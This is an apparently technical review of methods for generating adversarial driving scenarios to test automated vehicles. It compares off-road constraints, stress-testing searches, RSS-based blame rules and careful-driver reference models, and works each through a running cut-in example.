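A strict ranking compares two runs by the adversary's departures first. If these are equal, it compares collisions, and if those are also equal, it compares the gaps between the cars. It needs no penalty weights, and it still favours a run that was 5 cm outside the drivable area over one that was 5 m outside, so the search can work its way back to the road. This suits a genetic search, which only has to pick the better of two runs. Most reinforcement learning methods need a single number and can't use a ranking directly. Map error can also distort the ranking, because a false 1 cm departure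 would count for more than a real crash. Treating departures below 0.3 m as zero avoids this.

These methods can be combined. The hard constraint belongs in the final verdict, while a ranking or a graded penalty can guide the search.

Challenger uses weights that come close to a ranking. Lower scores are better, and the candidate path that gets closest to the tested vehicle has its score reduced by at most 1 point. Each timestep with the centre outside the drivable area normally adds between 5.1 and 6 points, because at least one corner is then outside as well, so closeness can never outweigh a severe departure. A timestep with only a corner outside adds between 0.85 and 1 point, so closeness could just outweigh one such timestep late in the path, but not two.

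The weights only affect which available candidate is selected, so if every candidate leaves the road, the selected one does too. The final filter discards scenes in which the adversary hits something, strays too far from the tested vehicle or never gets close to it, and scenes that the tested vehicle couldn't survive on its recorded path. It has no criterion for leaving the road, and Xu and colleagues give no off-road rate for the 156 scenes they kept.

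Those scenes were difficult for driving models. In open-loop tests, the average collision rate of planned paths rose from 0.29% to 3.95% for UniAD and from 0.26% to 7.05% for VAD. Without an off-road rate, readers can't tell how much of the increase involved an adversary that was off the road.

### How much the constraint changes in practice

The clearest evidence comes from Peng and colleagues' experiment, which switched parts of LD-Scene's objective on and off. LD-Scene generates traffic with a model trained on recorded driving and steers it with an objective that a language model partly wrote. One term makes the adversary attack, another penalises it for leaving the road or hitting other cars, and a third applies the same penalties to the surrounding traffic.

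| Terms switched on | Adversary hits the tested vehicle | Adversary leaves the road |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.26% | 11.44% |
| Attack | 39.68% | 13.15% |
| Attack and adversary's road term | 39.18% | 10.68% |
| All three | 40.75% | 12.52% |

Adding the adversary's road term reduced its off-road rate by about 2.5 percentage points and the collision rate by only half a point. On these figures, keeping the adversary on the road hardly weakens the attack.

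The table also shows that the adversary left the road in 11.44% of scenarios even with no instruction to attack, so most departures came from the traffic model or the map rather than from the search for a crash. The penalty didn't come close to eliminating them. The term for the surrounding traffic, which doesn't act on the adversary directly, raised the adversary's off-road rate by 1.8 points. That is not much less than the 2.5-point effect of the adversary's own term, so part of that effect may be chance.

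Asking for a stronger attack had a similar effect. When Peng and colleagues moved from a weak to a medium to a strong attack, the off-road rate rose from 10.81% to 12.52% to 14.53%. The collision rate rose from 30.63% to 40.75%, then fell to 39.33%, so the strong attack made the adversary leave the road more often than the medium one without causing more collisions.

*SafeMVDrive* (2025), which generates videos of near-collisions, found an effect in the same direction. Removing its on-road term increased the share of adversaries that entered non-drivable areas. Challenger's experiment can't settle the question because it removed the whole scoring function, including the reward for getting close.

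*SaFeR* (2026) tested a hard constraint on whether the tested vehicle could avoid a collision, rather than on the road edge. Without the constraint, the collision rate reached 82.7%, the highest of any variant, but only 52.7% of the scenarios had a solution. Many of the crashes were therefore useless for judging the tested vehicle.

Off-road rates from different papers may not be comparable because their denominators differ. Li, Liang and colleagues calculate the adversary's off-road rate only over scenarios that end in a collision with the tested vehicle, so their figure excludes cases where the adversary leaves the road and misses.

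### The dispute over real crashes

SEAL treats an adversary's departure from the road as a sign of unrealistic behaviour and penalises it. *RCG* (Stoler, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, deliberately drops this penalty. It argues that vehicles often leave the road in real crashes, so a departure doesn't make a dangerous scenario implausible.

The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because SEAL doesn't deduct points for departures during the search. It chooses the adversary's path by predicting how close the adversary will come to the tested vehicle and how much it will change that vehicle's driving. SEAL does exclude from the adversary's repertoire any short manoeuvre recorded shortly before a vehicle left the road. The realism score, calculated afterwards, also takes departures into account by comparing the adversary's turning, acceleration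 and off-road rate with those of the recorded driver it replaced.

That score is the average of three distances, one for each quantity, and lower is better. SEAL scored 0.108 and CAT 0.167, so SEAL's score is about 35% lower. Without the off-road distance, the averages are 0.139 and 0.214, and SEAL's is still about 35% lower. Nearly all of SEAL's advantage comes from more realistic acceleration, so the disputed penalty makes no difference to this comparison.

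RCG replaces the step in which a generator chooses the adversary's path with one based on real accidents. The researchers used software to reconstruct road users' movements from roughly 1,000 surveillance videos of accidents. They then selected 144 avoidable crashes by hand, which gave them the paths of 385 road users. They trained a neural network to represent each movement as a point, with safe, neutral and unsafe movements in different regions. The network trained first on a large collection of everyday traffic and then on the crashes.

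To attack a new scene, RCG takes 32 candidate paths and keeps the six that come closest to the tested vehicle's earlier runs. Of these, it picks the one whose point lies nearest to those of known unsafe movements. The researchers added this step to CAT and SEAL, trained driving policies on the results and tested the policies in seven sets of scenarios. The table gives the averages for the tested vehicle.

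| Scenarios used in training | Left the road | Crashed | Arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAT | 34.7% | 28.5% | 36.8% |
| CAT with RCG | 31.0% | 28.6% | 40.4% |
| SEAL | 28.9% | 31.3% | 39.8% |
| SEAL with RCG | 26.5% | 30.7% | 42.8% |

The policies reached their destinations more often with RCG, an average relative increase of 9.2%. Crashes hardly changed, and the improvement came mostly from the tested vehicle staying on the road. In several sets, the difference was smaller than the spread between the four training runs, but results did not get worse in any set.

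Dropping the penalty on the adversary didn't teach the tested vehicle to leave the road. But the results don't show that dropping it helped, because RCG also changed how the adversary's path was chosen. RCG's realism comparison omits the off-road column, so it doesn't show how often the new adversaries left the road.

The argument from real crashes also overlooks the difference between two kinds of departure. Cars in real accidents often skid onto the verge after a late swerve, but they don't typically drive along it to get a better angle on a target. RCG can't distinguish the two because the network receives no map. The researchers removed it because map information from accident videos may be unreliable. Their labels for the 385 paths record braking, swerving, speeding up and reversing, but not leaving the road.

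For training data, RCG's position is reasonable, since an occasional odd adversary does little harm if the tested vehicle can still respond. But when a crash is meant to count against the tested vehicle, the tester should have to show that the adversary's way of leaving the drivable area resembles what happens in real accidents. Counting how often and in what way vehicles leave the road in the 144 crashes would be a good start.

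### When a swerve scores better than slowing down

A scoring rule can favour leaving the road even if it doesn't refer to roads. One example is average displacement error, the average distance between a planned path and the path a human driver took. KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026) demonstrates the problem with a recorded drive at 100 km/h.

| Planned path | Average displacement error | Simplified NAVSIM score |
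|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane at 70 km/h | 18.75 m | 0.70 |
| Keep the speed and swerve 1.8 m off the road | 0.90 m | 0.00 |

A lower error is supposed to be better, so the swerve off the road appears about 20 times as good as slowing down. A car that drives 30 km/h slower falls 8.3 m further behind every second, so its average error over half-second steps up to four seconds is 18.75 m. The swerve never takes the car more than 1.8 m from the recorded path. Distances along the road are much larger than distances across it, but moving one metre sideways can take the car out of its lane and into a ditch.

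Adversarial tests have the same problem in reverse when they measure an attack by how far it moves the vehicle from its position at the same moment in the baseline run. With a success threshold of 1 m, an attack that makes the car slow down safely would succeed, while one that puts it off the road by moving it less than 1 m would fail. A search that maximised this deviation would favour attacks that slow the car. Measuring only sideways deviation helps, but a separate check is still needed for whether the car crosses the road edge.

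*NAVSIM* (2024) replaced the distance to the human path with a short simulation. The driving system plans four seconds ahead from real sensor data, the simulator carries out the plan, and the other road users replay their recorded movements. The score for a scene is

collision × drivable area × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

Each term lies between 0 and 1. The drivable-area term is 1 if the vehicle stays on the road and 0 if it doesn't, so progress and comfort can't compensate for leaving the road. The collision term is 0 if the vehicle is at fault in a crash with another road user and 0.5 if it hits a static object.

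This strict treatment noticeably affected the results. TransFuser, one of the best systems in the original comparison, averaged 97.7% on the collision term but only 92.8% on the drivable-area term. A test that measured only collisions would have missed its more common failure, leaving the drivable area.

A strict rule also makes map errors matter more, since one misplaced edge reduces a perfect drive's score to zero. The first version of NAVSIM dealt with this by removing scenes in which the human driver scored below 0.8. The second version, introduced in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025), instead ignores a violation if the human driver broke the same rule in the same scene. This covers labelling errors as well as sensible exceptions, such as briefly using the opposite lane to get round an obstacle.

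Adversarial tests can borrow this idea only in part. The human driver in the recording never met the adversary, so the recording can't show whether a good driver would have swerved onto the verge to avoid it. The benchmark has a similar limit, because its human filter applies to the original recorded scenes but not to their synthetic continuations (*CodeWAM*, 2026). Anyone who cites second-version scores should also name the evaluator used, because *Vault* (2026) reports separate results from an original and a corrected evaluator and compares methods only within one of them.

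NAVSIM can't replace an adversarial closed-loop test because the vehicle can't revise its plan during the four-second simulation, traffic in the first version doesn't react, and the score doesn't penalize certain collisions from behind. Such a test can still adopt NAVSIM's multiplicative scoring, which makes staying on the road a requirement in the final score rather than one of several ways to earn points. If the same score guides a search, it has the drawback of any hard constraint, because every departure scores zero, however small.

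### Road-edge rules for the cut-in

The cut-in template requires the adversary to always stay on the drivable area. This is slightly too strict, because the impact itself may knock the adversary off it, and the test would then discard a valid crash. The rule should apply from the start of the run until first contact.

| Item | Rule for the cut-in |
|---|---|
| Measurement | The whole outline of each car against the mapped edge, ten times a second |
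| Tolerance | 0.3 m, checked by replaying human drives on the same map |
| Adversary | Discard the run if it exceeds the tolerance before first contact. |
| Search | Rank runs by the adversary's deepest departure beyond the tolerance, then by the gap between the cars. |
| Tested vehicle | Record the depth, duration and time of every departure beyond the tolerance as a secondary event. |
| Departure without contact | Keep the run, and note whether braking alone would have avoided the crash. |

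Under these rules, run E is discarded if the adversary crossed the edge by more than 0.3 m. Run C stays in the results as a 0.4 m departure without contact, with a note that moderate braking would have been enough. In run D, the tested vehicle clipped the adversary before sliding off the road, so the crash is recorded as the primary event and the departure as its consequence.

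## Limiting the adversary by rules, likelihood and blame

A rule that keeps the adversary on the drivable area does not stop it from ramming the tested vehicle from the next lane. Such a crash would not be evidence of a fault in the tested driving system.

*Automatic Testing With Reusable Adversarial Agents* (Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a chase on a grid. The tested player steps away from a pursuer and loses if the pursuer gets too close. A pursuer that can jump to any square wins at once, so the test doesn't show how well the tested player escapes. A pursuer that can move only one square at a time has to trap the tested player in a corner, which exposes a weakness.

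In one general definition of attack success, the tester writes a formula, φ, for acceptable behaviour by the adversary and another, ψ, for correct behaviour by the tested vehicle. An attack succeeds if the adversary satisfies φ and the tested vehicle violates ψ. If the adversary is a lead car on a highway, for example, φ might require that it never reverses and that it obeys traffic law.

The definition does not specify what φ should contain. Testers have mostly tried fixed rules for the adversary, a preference for likely behaviour, and a requirement that the tested vehicle be to blame.

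### Rules that keep the attacker safe and within the law

ACERO, a tool that Song and colleagues published in 2023, searches for manoeuvres that make an automated car fail while the attacker stays unharmed and can deny bad intent. They ran it in the CARLA simulator against the open-source systems openpilot, which assists a human driver, and Autoware, which can drive without one in defined areas.

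They derived seven duties for the tested vehicle from US government safety standards and ran 1,000 tests of each. TTC in the table means time to collision.

| Duty of the tested vehicle | Must always hold | Software | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in its lane | Distance to the area outside the lane > 0 | openpilot | 101 |
| Keep out of restricted areas | Distance to the area > 0 | Autoware | 0 |
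| Follow the car ahead | TTC > τ | openpilot | 118 |
| Respond to static obstacles | TTC > τ | Autoware | 14 |
| Respond to cut-ins | TTC > τ | Autoware | 57 |
| Respond to oncoming vehicles | TTC > τ | Autoware | 22 |
| Respond to pedestrians, cyclists and animals | TTC > τ | Autoware | 29 |

The limit τ is the time the vehicle needs to stop at full braking, plus a human reaction time in the case of car-following. The search attacks one duty at a time because steering a car towards a pavement requires different manoeuvres from steering it into another car.

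The attacker has seven constraints of its own.

| Constraint on the attacker | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| Obey signals and signs | Running red lights, speeding |
| Drive in the direction of the road | Approaching head-on in the wrong lane |
| Never brake and accelerate at once | Losing control |
| Keep throttle, brake and steering each below 60% of their maximum | Brake checks and violent swerves |
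| Keep the TTC to everything above 0 | Touching anyone |
| Keep the TTC to the car ahead above τ | Tailgating |
| Keep the TTC above τ when changing lanes | Tight cut-ins |

ACERO enforces the rules one command at a time. It tries a set of candidate commands in the simulator, rewinding the scene after each, and discards any that break a constraint. It then carries out the remaining command that brings the tested vehicle closest to violating its duty.

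The 7,000 tests produced 341 violations, 219 by openpilot and 122 by Autoware. Song and colleagues grouped them by the shape of the attacker's path into 28 clusters, 13 for openpilot and 15 for Autoware. The number of clusters depends on the similarity threshold, which they set separately for different duties. The violation totals can't be used to rank the two systems, since no duty was tested on both.

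The collision duties may be flawed, because under a literal reading the tested vehicle can violate them even if it brakes perfectly. In the running example, the adversary cuts in 10 m ahead and the cars close at 5 m/s, so the TTC is 2 seconds. A car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² needs 2.5 seconds to stop, so the tested vehicle would violate its duty as soon as the adversary cut in. This doesn't seem to have inflated the results, because all 240 violations of the collision duties ended in a crash. The 91 violations without a crash were all lane departures.

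The attacks that satisfy the constraints are more interesting than ramming. In one, the attacker brakes in front of openpilot and then speeds up and turns right, hiding a bend for about a second. Openpilot drives straight into a wall. In another, the attacker feints a lane change in front of Autoware near a stopped police car. Autoware's prediction software confuses the two vehicles and predicts that the police car will turn right, so Autoware drives into it.

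None of the simulated cars had automatic emergency braking, which might have prevented some of the crashes. The attacks are also fragile. When Song and colleagues added random errors of up to 5% to the attacker's commands, only about a quarter of the repeats still succeeded within the constraints.

If braking force is roughly proportional to the command, the 60% limit on the brake still allows a deceleration of almost 5 m/s² (60% of 8 m/s²), which is a hard stop for anyone following closely. The lane-change rule is much stricter. With a τ of 2.5 seconds, it would reject the example cut-in, although moderate braking is enough to avoid that crash.

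### Searching for the most likely failure

Fixed rules treat all permitted behaviour alike, however odd. Adaptive stress testing, which researchers first used on aircraft collision-avoidance software, instead looks for the failure that needs the least unusual behaviour. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, state the problem as

maximise P(run), subject to the run ending in a failure,

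where P(run) is the probability of everything the test controls, such as a pedestrian's movements and the errors in the car's sensors. A learning algorithm chooses these disturbances step by step and receives

- 0 when a failure occurs
- a large penalty if time runs out without one, often with an extra penalty for the remaining distance
- a smaller penalty at every other step, which grows as the disturbance becomes less likely.

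The step penalties are based on logarithms because adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities. Two independent disturbances with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2 have a joint probability of 0.02, and log 0.1 + log 0.2 = log 0.02. The run with the smallest total penalty is therefore the most probable one.

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer give two reasons for searching for the most likely failure. It gives engineers something to fix, and its probability is an upper bound on the probability of any other failure. This bound applies only to individual failures. A thousand different failures, each almost as likely as the most likely one, would together be nearly a thousand times as probable. They also acknowledge that the search can settle on a failure that isn't the most likely. The probability of that failure would not be an upper bound for the others.

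In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) applied the method to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing at about 11 m/s. They deducted 10,000 points for a run without a collision, plus 1,000 for every metre between the car and the nearest pedestrian. They used the Mahalanobis distance M as a stand-in for probability and deducted log(1 + M) at each step. M measures how far a disturbance lies from the average in units of its usual spread.

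This stand-in can change which failure appears most likely. Suppose a pedestrian can reach the car through six small changes of pace, each with M = 1, or one violent lurch with M = 6. The pedestrian model is a normal distribution, so the log-probability falls by M²/2. The small changes therefore lower it by 6 × ½ = 3 and the lurch lowers it by 18, which makes the lurch about three million times less likely. Under the published penalty, the small changes are penalized by 6 × log 2 = 4.2 and the lurch by only log 7 = 1.9, so the search would rank the lurch higher.

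The results show a more basic problem. Scores closer to zero mean that the crash needed less unusual behaviour.

| Starting position | Best score | Whose fault, according to the paper |
|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m from the centre of the car's lane | −62 | Pedestrian |
| One pedestrian, 4 m from it | −1.7 | Tested vehicle |
| Two pedestrians, one on each side | −52 | Pedestrian |

When the pedestrian started 4 m away, the search found a real defect. The driving software ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into the road, so the car hit a pedestrian who kept walking. The fix is to make the software also consider people beyond the kerb. From the other starting positions, the pedestrian entered the road and moved towards the car. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues say that such crashes don't help the designer improve the system.

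A search for the most likely failure can't rule out collisions that are the pedestrian's fault, because it counts any collision as a failure. The pedestrian model also made these collisions seem too likely. It assumed that people hold their course on average, wherever the car is, so it treated walking into a moving car as no less likely than making the same movement on an empty road. Real pedestrians try to avoid being hit. A better model would treat these collisions as less likely, but the search would still return them if it found no others.

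### Assigning blame with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues proposed counting only collisions for which the tested vehicle was responsible. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) applies this criterion using Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. If everyone followed the rules, there would be no collisions, so a road user who breaks them in a dangerous situation is responsible for the crash.

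A situation becomes dangerous when the distance between two road users falls below a safe minimum. For two cars travelling in the same direction, this is

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)²/(2b) − v₂²/(2B), or zero if the result is negative.

The rear car travels at v₁ and the front car at v₂. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond and may accelerate during that time at a rate of up to a. It must then brake at b or harder, while the front car may brake as hard as B. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. A similar formula covers sideways distance.

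Corso and colleagues checked the tested vehicle's response against the rules at every time step and counted a crash only if the share of improper steps exceeded a threshold. They also used this share to guide the search when a run ended without a valid crash. The reward as printed has a sign error. It subtracts the share, which penalises runs in which the vehicle behaved badly, although the search should favour them. The earlier reward subtracted the distance between car and pedestrian because the search should reduce that distance.

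The results went the intended way, so the software presumably had the right sign. The researchers sampled 1,000 runs from each trained adversary and examined those that ended in a collision. With the original reward, the vehicle was not at fault in most of the collisions. With RSS, every collision included some improper behaviour, and in most of them the vehicle responded improperly in more than a quarter of the time steps. In one of these collisions, sensor noise made the vehicle fail to stop for a pedestrian who walked out in front of it.

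Another term in the same paper favours failures that differ from earlier ones. To compare two paths, it divides each into the same number of segments and averages the distances between the centres of matching segments. A new crash that is 2 m from one earlier failure and 6 m from another by this measure has an average dissimilarity of 4 m, and earns points in proportion to that average. The test used two cars and two pedestrians and returned 25 failures for each reward.

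| Failure | Original reward | With the dissimilarity term |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian gets too close to the car | 25 | 15 |
| Car gets too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| One car gets too close to the other | 0 | 6 |

The dissimilarity term alone, without any rule about blame, found ten failures that might point to a defect. The pedestrian was still to blame for the other 15. Corso and colleagues left combining the two terms for later work.

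RSS verdicts depend heavily on the parameter values chosen. Corso and colleagues assumed braking of 0.7 g (6.9 m/s²) for both cars and no reaction time, because their simulated car had none. For the cut-in, with the rear car at 20 m/s and the front car at 15 m/s, these values give a safe distance of 12.8 m. A more cautious tester might assume that the rear car takes one second to react, accelerates at 1 m/s² during that second and then brakes at 5 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The safe distance is then 50.5 m.

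The larger distance can clear the tested vehicle of blame, even though it seems stricter. In the version of the rules Corso and colleagues used, danger begins when the cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways, and the required response depends on which distance became unsafe last. For example, the sideways distance might become unsafe while the adversary is moving over, 16 m ahead.

With a safe distance of 12.8 m, the cars are still far enough apart lengthwise at that moment. The lengthwise distance becomes unsafe last, when the gap shrinks to 12.8 m, and the tested vehicle then has to brake. With a safe distance of 50.5 m, the lengthwise distance is already unsafe, so the sideways distance becomes unsafe last. Both cars must then stop moving sideways towards each other, which the tested vehicle does by staying in its lane. It could therefore drive into the adversary without braking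 and remain blameless.

The full RSS model also requires a vehicle to avoid any accident it can avoid without causing another. Testers who leave this requirement out may discard crashes that an attentive driver would have prevented.

### Rewarding only the tested vehicle's mistakes

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2020) put blame into the attacker's reward in *Generating Socially Acceptable Perturbations for Efficient Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles*. They trained an attacker on a simulated three-lane highway, where it could make the tested vehicle hit any car. In most types of crash, the attacker earned the following:

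| Who was at fault | Did not try to avoid the crash | Tried to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Tested vehicle | +1 | +0.5 |
| Another car | −1 | −0.5 |

The rules for fault are simple. In a rear-end crash, the rear car is at fault and should have braked hard. A car that changes lanes into another car is at fault and should have abandoned the lane change. If two cars move into the same lane from opposite sides, the car coming from the left bears most of the responsibility, following Chinese law.

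The next table gives the number of crashes in a million simulated episodes.

| Cars on the road | Tested vehicle at fault, no attacker | Tested vehicle at fault, with attacker | Another car at fault despite trying to avoid the crash, with attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51 | 1,172 | 657 |
| 15 | 69 | 755 | 448 |
| 20 | 45 | 677 | 598 |

The attacker made the tested vehicle cause 11 to 23 times as many crashes, but at the lowest traffic density it still provoked only about one such crash per 850 episodes. Despite the penalty, crashes in which another car was at fault remained the largest category in the published table. The paper's text mistakenly counts them among the crashes the tested vehicle was responsible for. The paper doesn't report the crashes in which another car was at fault and did nothing to avoid them.

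The scheme assigns fault using only the last one-second simulation step before the crash, so it can fault a driver who could not have avoided the collision. Suppose the adversary finishes its cut-in 6 m ahead instead of 10 m. At a closing speed of 5 m/s, the cars touch after 1.2 seconds if nobody brakes. A driver who reacts in one second has 1 m left and would need to brake at 5²/(2 × 1) = 12.5 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can deliver. But the adversary is already squarely in the lane by the last step, so the scheme faults the rear car and rewards the adversary.

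In *Adversarial Stress Test for Autonomous Vehicle via Series Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2024; journal issue 2025), Cai, Bai and colleagues combined the two ideas that Corso and colleagues had tested separately. They trained 100 adversaries one after another. An adversary earned points for a crash based on how much it differed from up to 15 stored scenarios, plus a bonus for the share of time steps that were critical under RSS. To compare runs of different lengths, they used dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses two recordings until they match as closely as possible.

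They tested two driving systems in CARLA, both at an unprotected left turn and a pedestrian crossing. The average share of RSS-critical steps rose from 1.79% to 3.55%, and the share of accidents blamed on the tested vehicle rose by up to 16.3%. Adding the diversity term led to slightly fewer crashes blamed on the vehicle than using RSS alone.

This reward depends less on blame than its description suggests. The description defines a critical step as an improper response, but the formula counts every step in which either the lengthwise or the sideways distance is too small. An adversary can therefore earn the bonus by driving close to a vehicle that is responding correctly. Crashes also count with or without the bonus, so a crash caused by the adversary can still earn points for being new.

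The baseline blame rate also varies with the scenario. Even without the RSS term, the tested vehicle was to blame for nearly 90% of the accidents at the pedestrian crossing, compared with about half at the left turn. Cai and colleagues explain that slow pedestrians can hardly threaten a fast car. In the two-pedestrian test of Corso and colleagues, the original reward produced only failures caused by pedestrians, often when the car had already stopped. A blame rate is therefore of little use for evaluating a driving system unless the reader knows how the scene was set up and who judged the fault.

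### Plausibility as a goal or as a gate

Limiting the adversary can increase the number of crashes, as Li, Deng and Sun (2026) found in *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search*. They searched for collisions on simulated streets from four accident-prone areas of Hong Kong, using a method that builds a tree of possible actions and spends more simulations on the promising branches. Besides collisions, the score took account of harsh acceleration, sharp turns, distance from the lane centre and two measures of how dangerously the car was driving.

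| | Collisions only | With plausibility goals |
|---|---|---|
| Searches that produced a collision | 75.6% | 85.0% |
| New collision trajectories per run | 381 | 428 |

The goals may have helped by narrowing the search. The chosen actions were mostly hard braking with the goals, but were spread almost evenly over dangerous manoeuvres without them. Li, Deng and Sun consider the hard braking realistic because drivers often brake hard before real crashes. It may also mean that the search found rear-end crashes the adversary had provoked by brake-checking, which ACERO's 60% limit is meant to prevent.

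When choosing between branches, the method at first favours actions that might turn out well but have had few trials. Deeper in the tree, or after enough trials, it switches to actions that look good even on a pessimistic estimate. This cut the penalty for harsh acceleration from 107 to 52 points.

The higher crash rate isn't evidence about an automated driving system, though. The search controls the car that crashes, and the surrounding traffic follows a standard driver model. There is no separate vehicle under test and no check on which vehicle caused the collision.

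Li, Deng and Sun treat plausibility as a goal because hard constraints take a lot of computation in their setting and, they argue, contradict the purpose of producing failures. That contradiction arises because the same car is both the adversary and the vehicle under test. The definition by Qin and colleagues separates the two, so the adversary can obey its constraints while the tested vehicle fails.

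*KG-ASG* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) imposed hard constraints and measured their drawbacks. One adversary may hit the tested vehicle, and up to two supporting cars may crowd it without touching it. Candidate paths must also pass checks on traffic rules and on physical limits such as acceleration.

| Checks switched on | Attack success rate | Acceleration violations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 58.8% |
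| Traffic rules | 92.6% | 89.8% |
| Physical limits | 84.4% | 13.0% |
| Both | 92.4% | 13.0% |

The two checks together caused a drop of less than four percentage points. Traffic rules alone made the adversary's acceleration much less realistic, apparently because the search replaced illegal paths with violent but legal ones. Testers who add one constraint should therefore check whether the adversary's behavior has become worse in other ways.

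Two of the figures are puzzling. Adding traffic rules to the physical limits raised the success rate by eight points, which a filter that only rejects candidates shouldn't do. The acceleration violation rate was still 13%, even though the paper describes the physical limits as a hard gate. The constraints would probably reduce the success rate more in a realistic test than the paper reports, because the tested vehicle replayed a recorded path and couldn't respond. Against a vehicle with a learned driving policy, the full method succeeded only 39% of the time, and the paper gives no unconstrained success rate for comparison.

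The paper's term "attribution" can also mislead, because it refers to which adversary hit the tested vehicle, not to who was at fault. Even when a single adversary is clearly identified, the collision may be entirely that adversary's fault.

### What the limits hide

Song and colleagues acknowledge that their constraints narrow the range of attacks ACERO can find. When they switched the constraints off for 100 further tests of car-following and cut-ins, they found 24 and 27 crashes, respectively, between the attacker and the tested vehicle. That is at least three times the rate of violations found with the constraints on, whether they ran 100 tests in total or 100 for each duty. They don't count these crashes as successes because the attacker's car was hit.

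That is the right decision for their security question. But an automated car will meet people who run red lights, tailgate and brake without reason, and a developer who tests only against lawful drivers won't learn how the car copes with them. Some of the 51 crashes may have been unavoidable and others may have been due to slow braking, but a count of collisions doesn't distinguish between the two.

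Limiting tests to likely behaviour excludes rare behaviour, including behaviour whose probability the model underestimates. For example, a model of steadily walking adults would assign almost no probability to a child suddenly running after a ball. Likelihood is also a poor guide for security tests, because attackers choose what they do.

A blame rule can hide defects by discarding crashes in which someone else made the first mistake. A pedestrian who steps out against a red light 40 m ahead is at fault, but a car travelling at 11 m/s has plenty of room to stop and should do so. If the car hits the pedestrian and the rule discards the run, the developer won't see that the car failed to stop.

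The limits also conflict. Applying them to Run B of the cut-in, in which the tested vehicle brakes late at 3.5 m/s² and hits the adversary, gives the following verdicts.

| Limit on the adversary | Does run B count? |
|---|---|
| ACERO's constraints | No, because the adversary gets hit |
| Adaptive stress testing, any collision | Yes, with a score that depends on how unusual the cut-in is |
| RSS with a safe distance of 12.8 m | Yes, because the tested vehicle brakes late and too gently |
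| RSS with a safe distance of 50.5 m, without the duty to avoid avoidable accidents | No, because the tested vehicle stayed in its lane |
| Fault judged in the last second | Yes, because the rear car is at fault |

A tester looking for defects would want to keep this run, but two of the five methods would throw it away.

### Limits for the cut-in

The cut-in template's rules on distance and speed already stop the adversary from swerving into the tested vehicle or braking in front of it. The remaining limits work better as labels than as filters, because a tester can still look at a labelled run later.

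| Limit | Rule for the cut-in | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | The adversary's acceleration, braking and steering stay within what the simulated car can do. | Discard runs that break it. |
| Template | Lane change completed at least 10 m ahead, constant speed afterwards | Exclude runs that break it from the success count, but keep them in a separate list. |
| Traffic law | Speed limit, signals and direction of travel | Record which rule the adversary broke, if any. |
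| Likelihood | How often recorded drivers cut in with a similar gap and speed difference | Decide which failures to examine first. |
| Blame | RSS verdict with a short and a long safe distance | Record both verdicts and inspect any run on which they differ. |

The tester should also run part of the search without the template's 10 m rule. If the tested vehicle crashes after an 11 m cut-in, it will probably also crash after a 9 m one, and the runs that the rule would have excluded show how quickly its performance worsens beyond the limit.

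## Judging whether a competent driver would have avoided the crash

A driver who cuts in too closely may be to blame for the resulting crash, but an attentive driver behind might still have avoided it. Testers can check this with a method researchers call counterfactual replay. They keep the adversary's recorded path, replace the tested vehicle's response with a reference driver's, and see whether the cars still collide.

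*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* turns the idea into a formula. Let A be the adversary's path, and let C be 1 if a run ends in a collision and 0 if it doesn't. The collision is attributable to the tested vehicle if

C(tested vehicle, A) = 1 and C(reference driver, A) = 0.

The cut-in shows how this works. Suppose the reference driver takes 0.75 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². The cars close at 5 m/s, so the driver needs a gap of

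5 × 0.75 + 5²/(2 × 6) = 3.75 + 2.08 = 5.8 m.

If the gap starts at 10 m, a competent driver stops closing in with 4.2 m to spare, so the crash in run B is attributable to the tested vehicle. With a starting gap of 4 m, only 0.25 m is left when the driver's brakes come on, and the cars collide at a closing speed of 4.7 m/s, so that crash is not evidence against the tested vehicle.

The formula does not account for impact speed. If the adversary finishes its lane change 5.5 m ahead, the reference driver hits it at 2 m/s, while a tested vehicle that never brakes hits it at 5 m/s. The formula still classifies the tested vehicle's crash as unavoidable, so testers should record both impact speeds.

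### The careful driver in regulations

The best-known reference drivers come from *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h. Such a system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". An annex offers two models of a competent and careful driver as guidance on what counts as preventable. It applies them to three situations: another car cuts in, the car ahead suddenly leaves the lane, or the car ahead suddenly brakes.

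Both models respond only by braking. The table gives their settings for a cut-in, and the last row shows the gap each would need in the running example.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the response | The other car's centre strays more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane | Either of two risk measures rises above zero |
| Time to judge the risk | 0.4 s | None |
| Delay before braking | 0.75 s | 0.75 s |
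| Braking | 7.6 m/s², reached after 0.6 s | Anything up to 6 m/s², depending on the risk, building up at 12.65 m/s³ |
| Gap needed in the cut-in | 8.8 m | 7.0 m at full braking |

These gaps are longer than 5.8 m because real brakes take time to build up force. The figure for Model 1 also assumes that the driver starts judging the risk only once the adversary is in place. A driver who noticed the lane change earlier would need less room.

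Both models avoid the crash from 10 m, and neither avoids it from 4 m. From 8 m, only Model 2 avoids it. Model 1 brakes harder, but its extra 0.4 seconds of delay use up 2 m of the gap.

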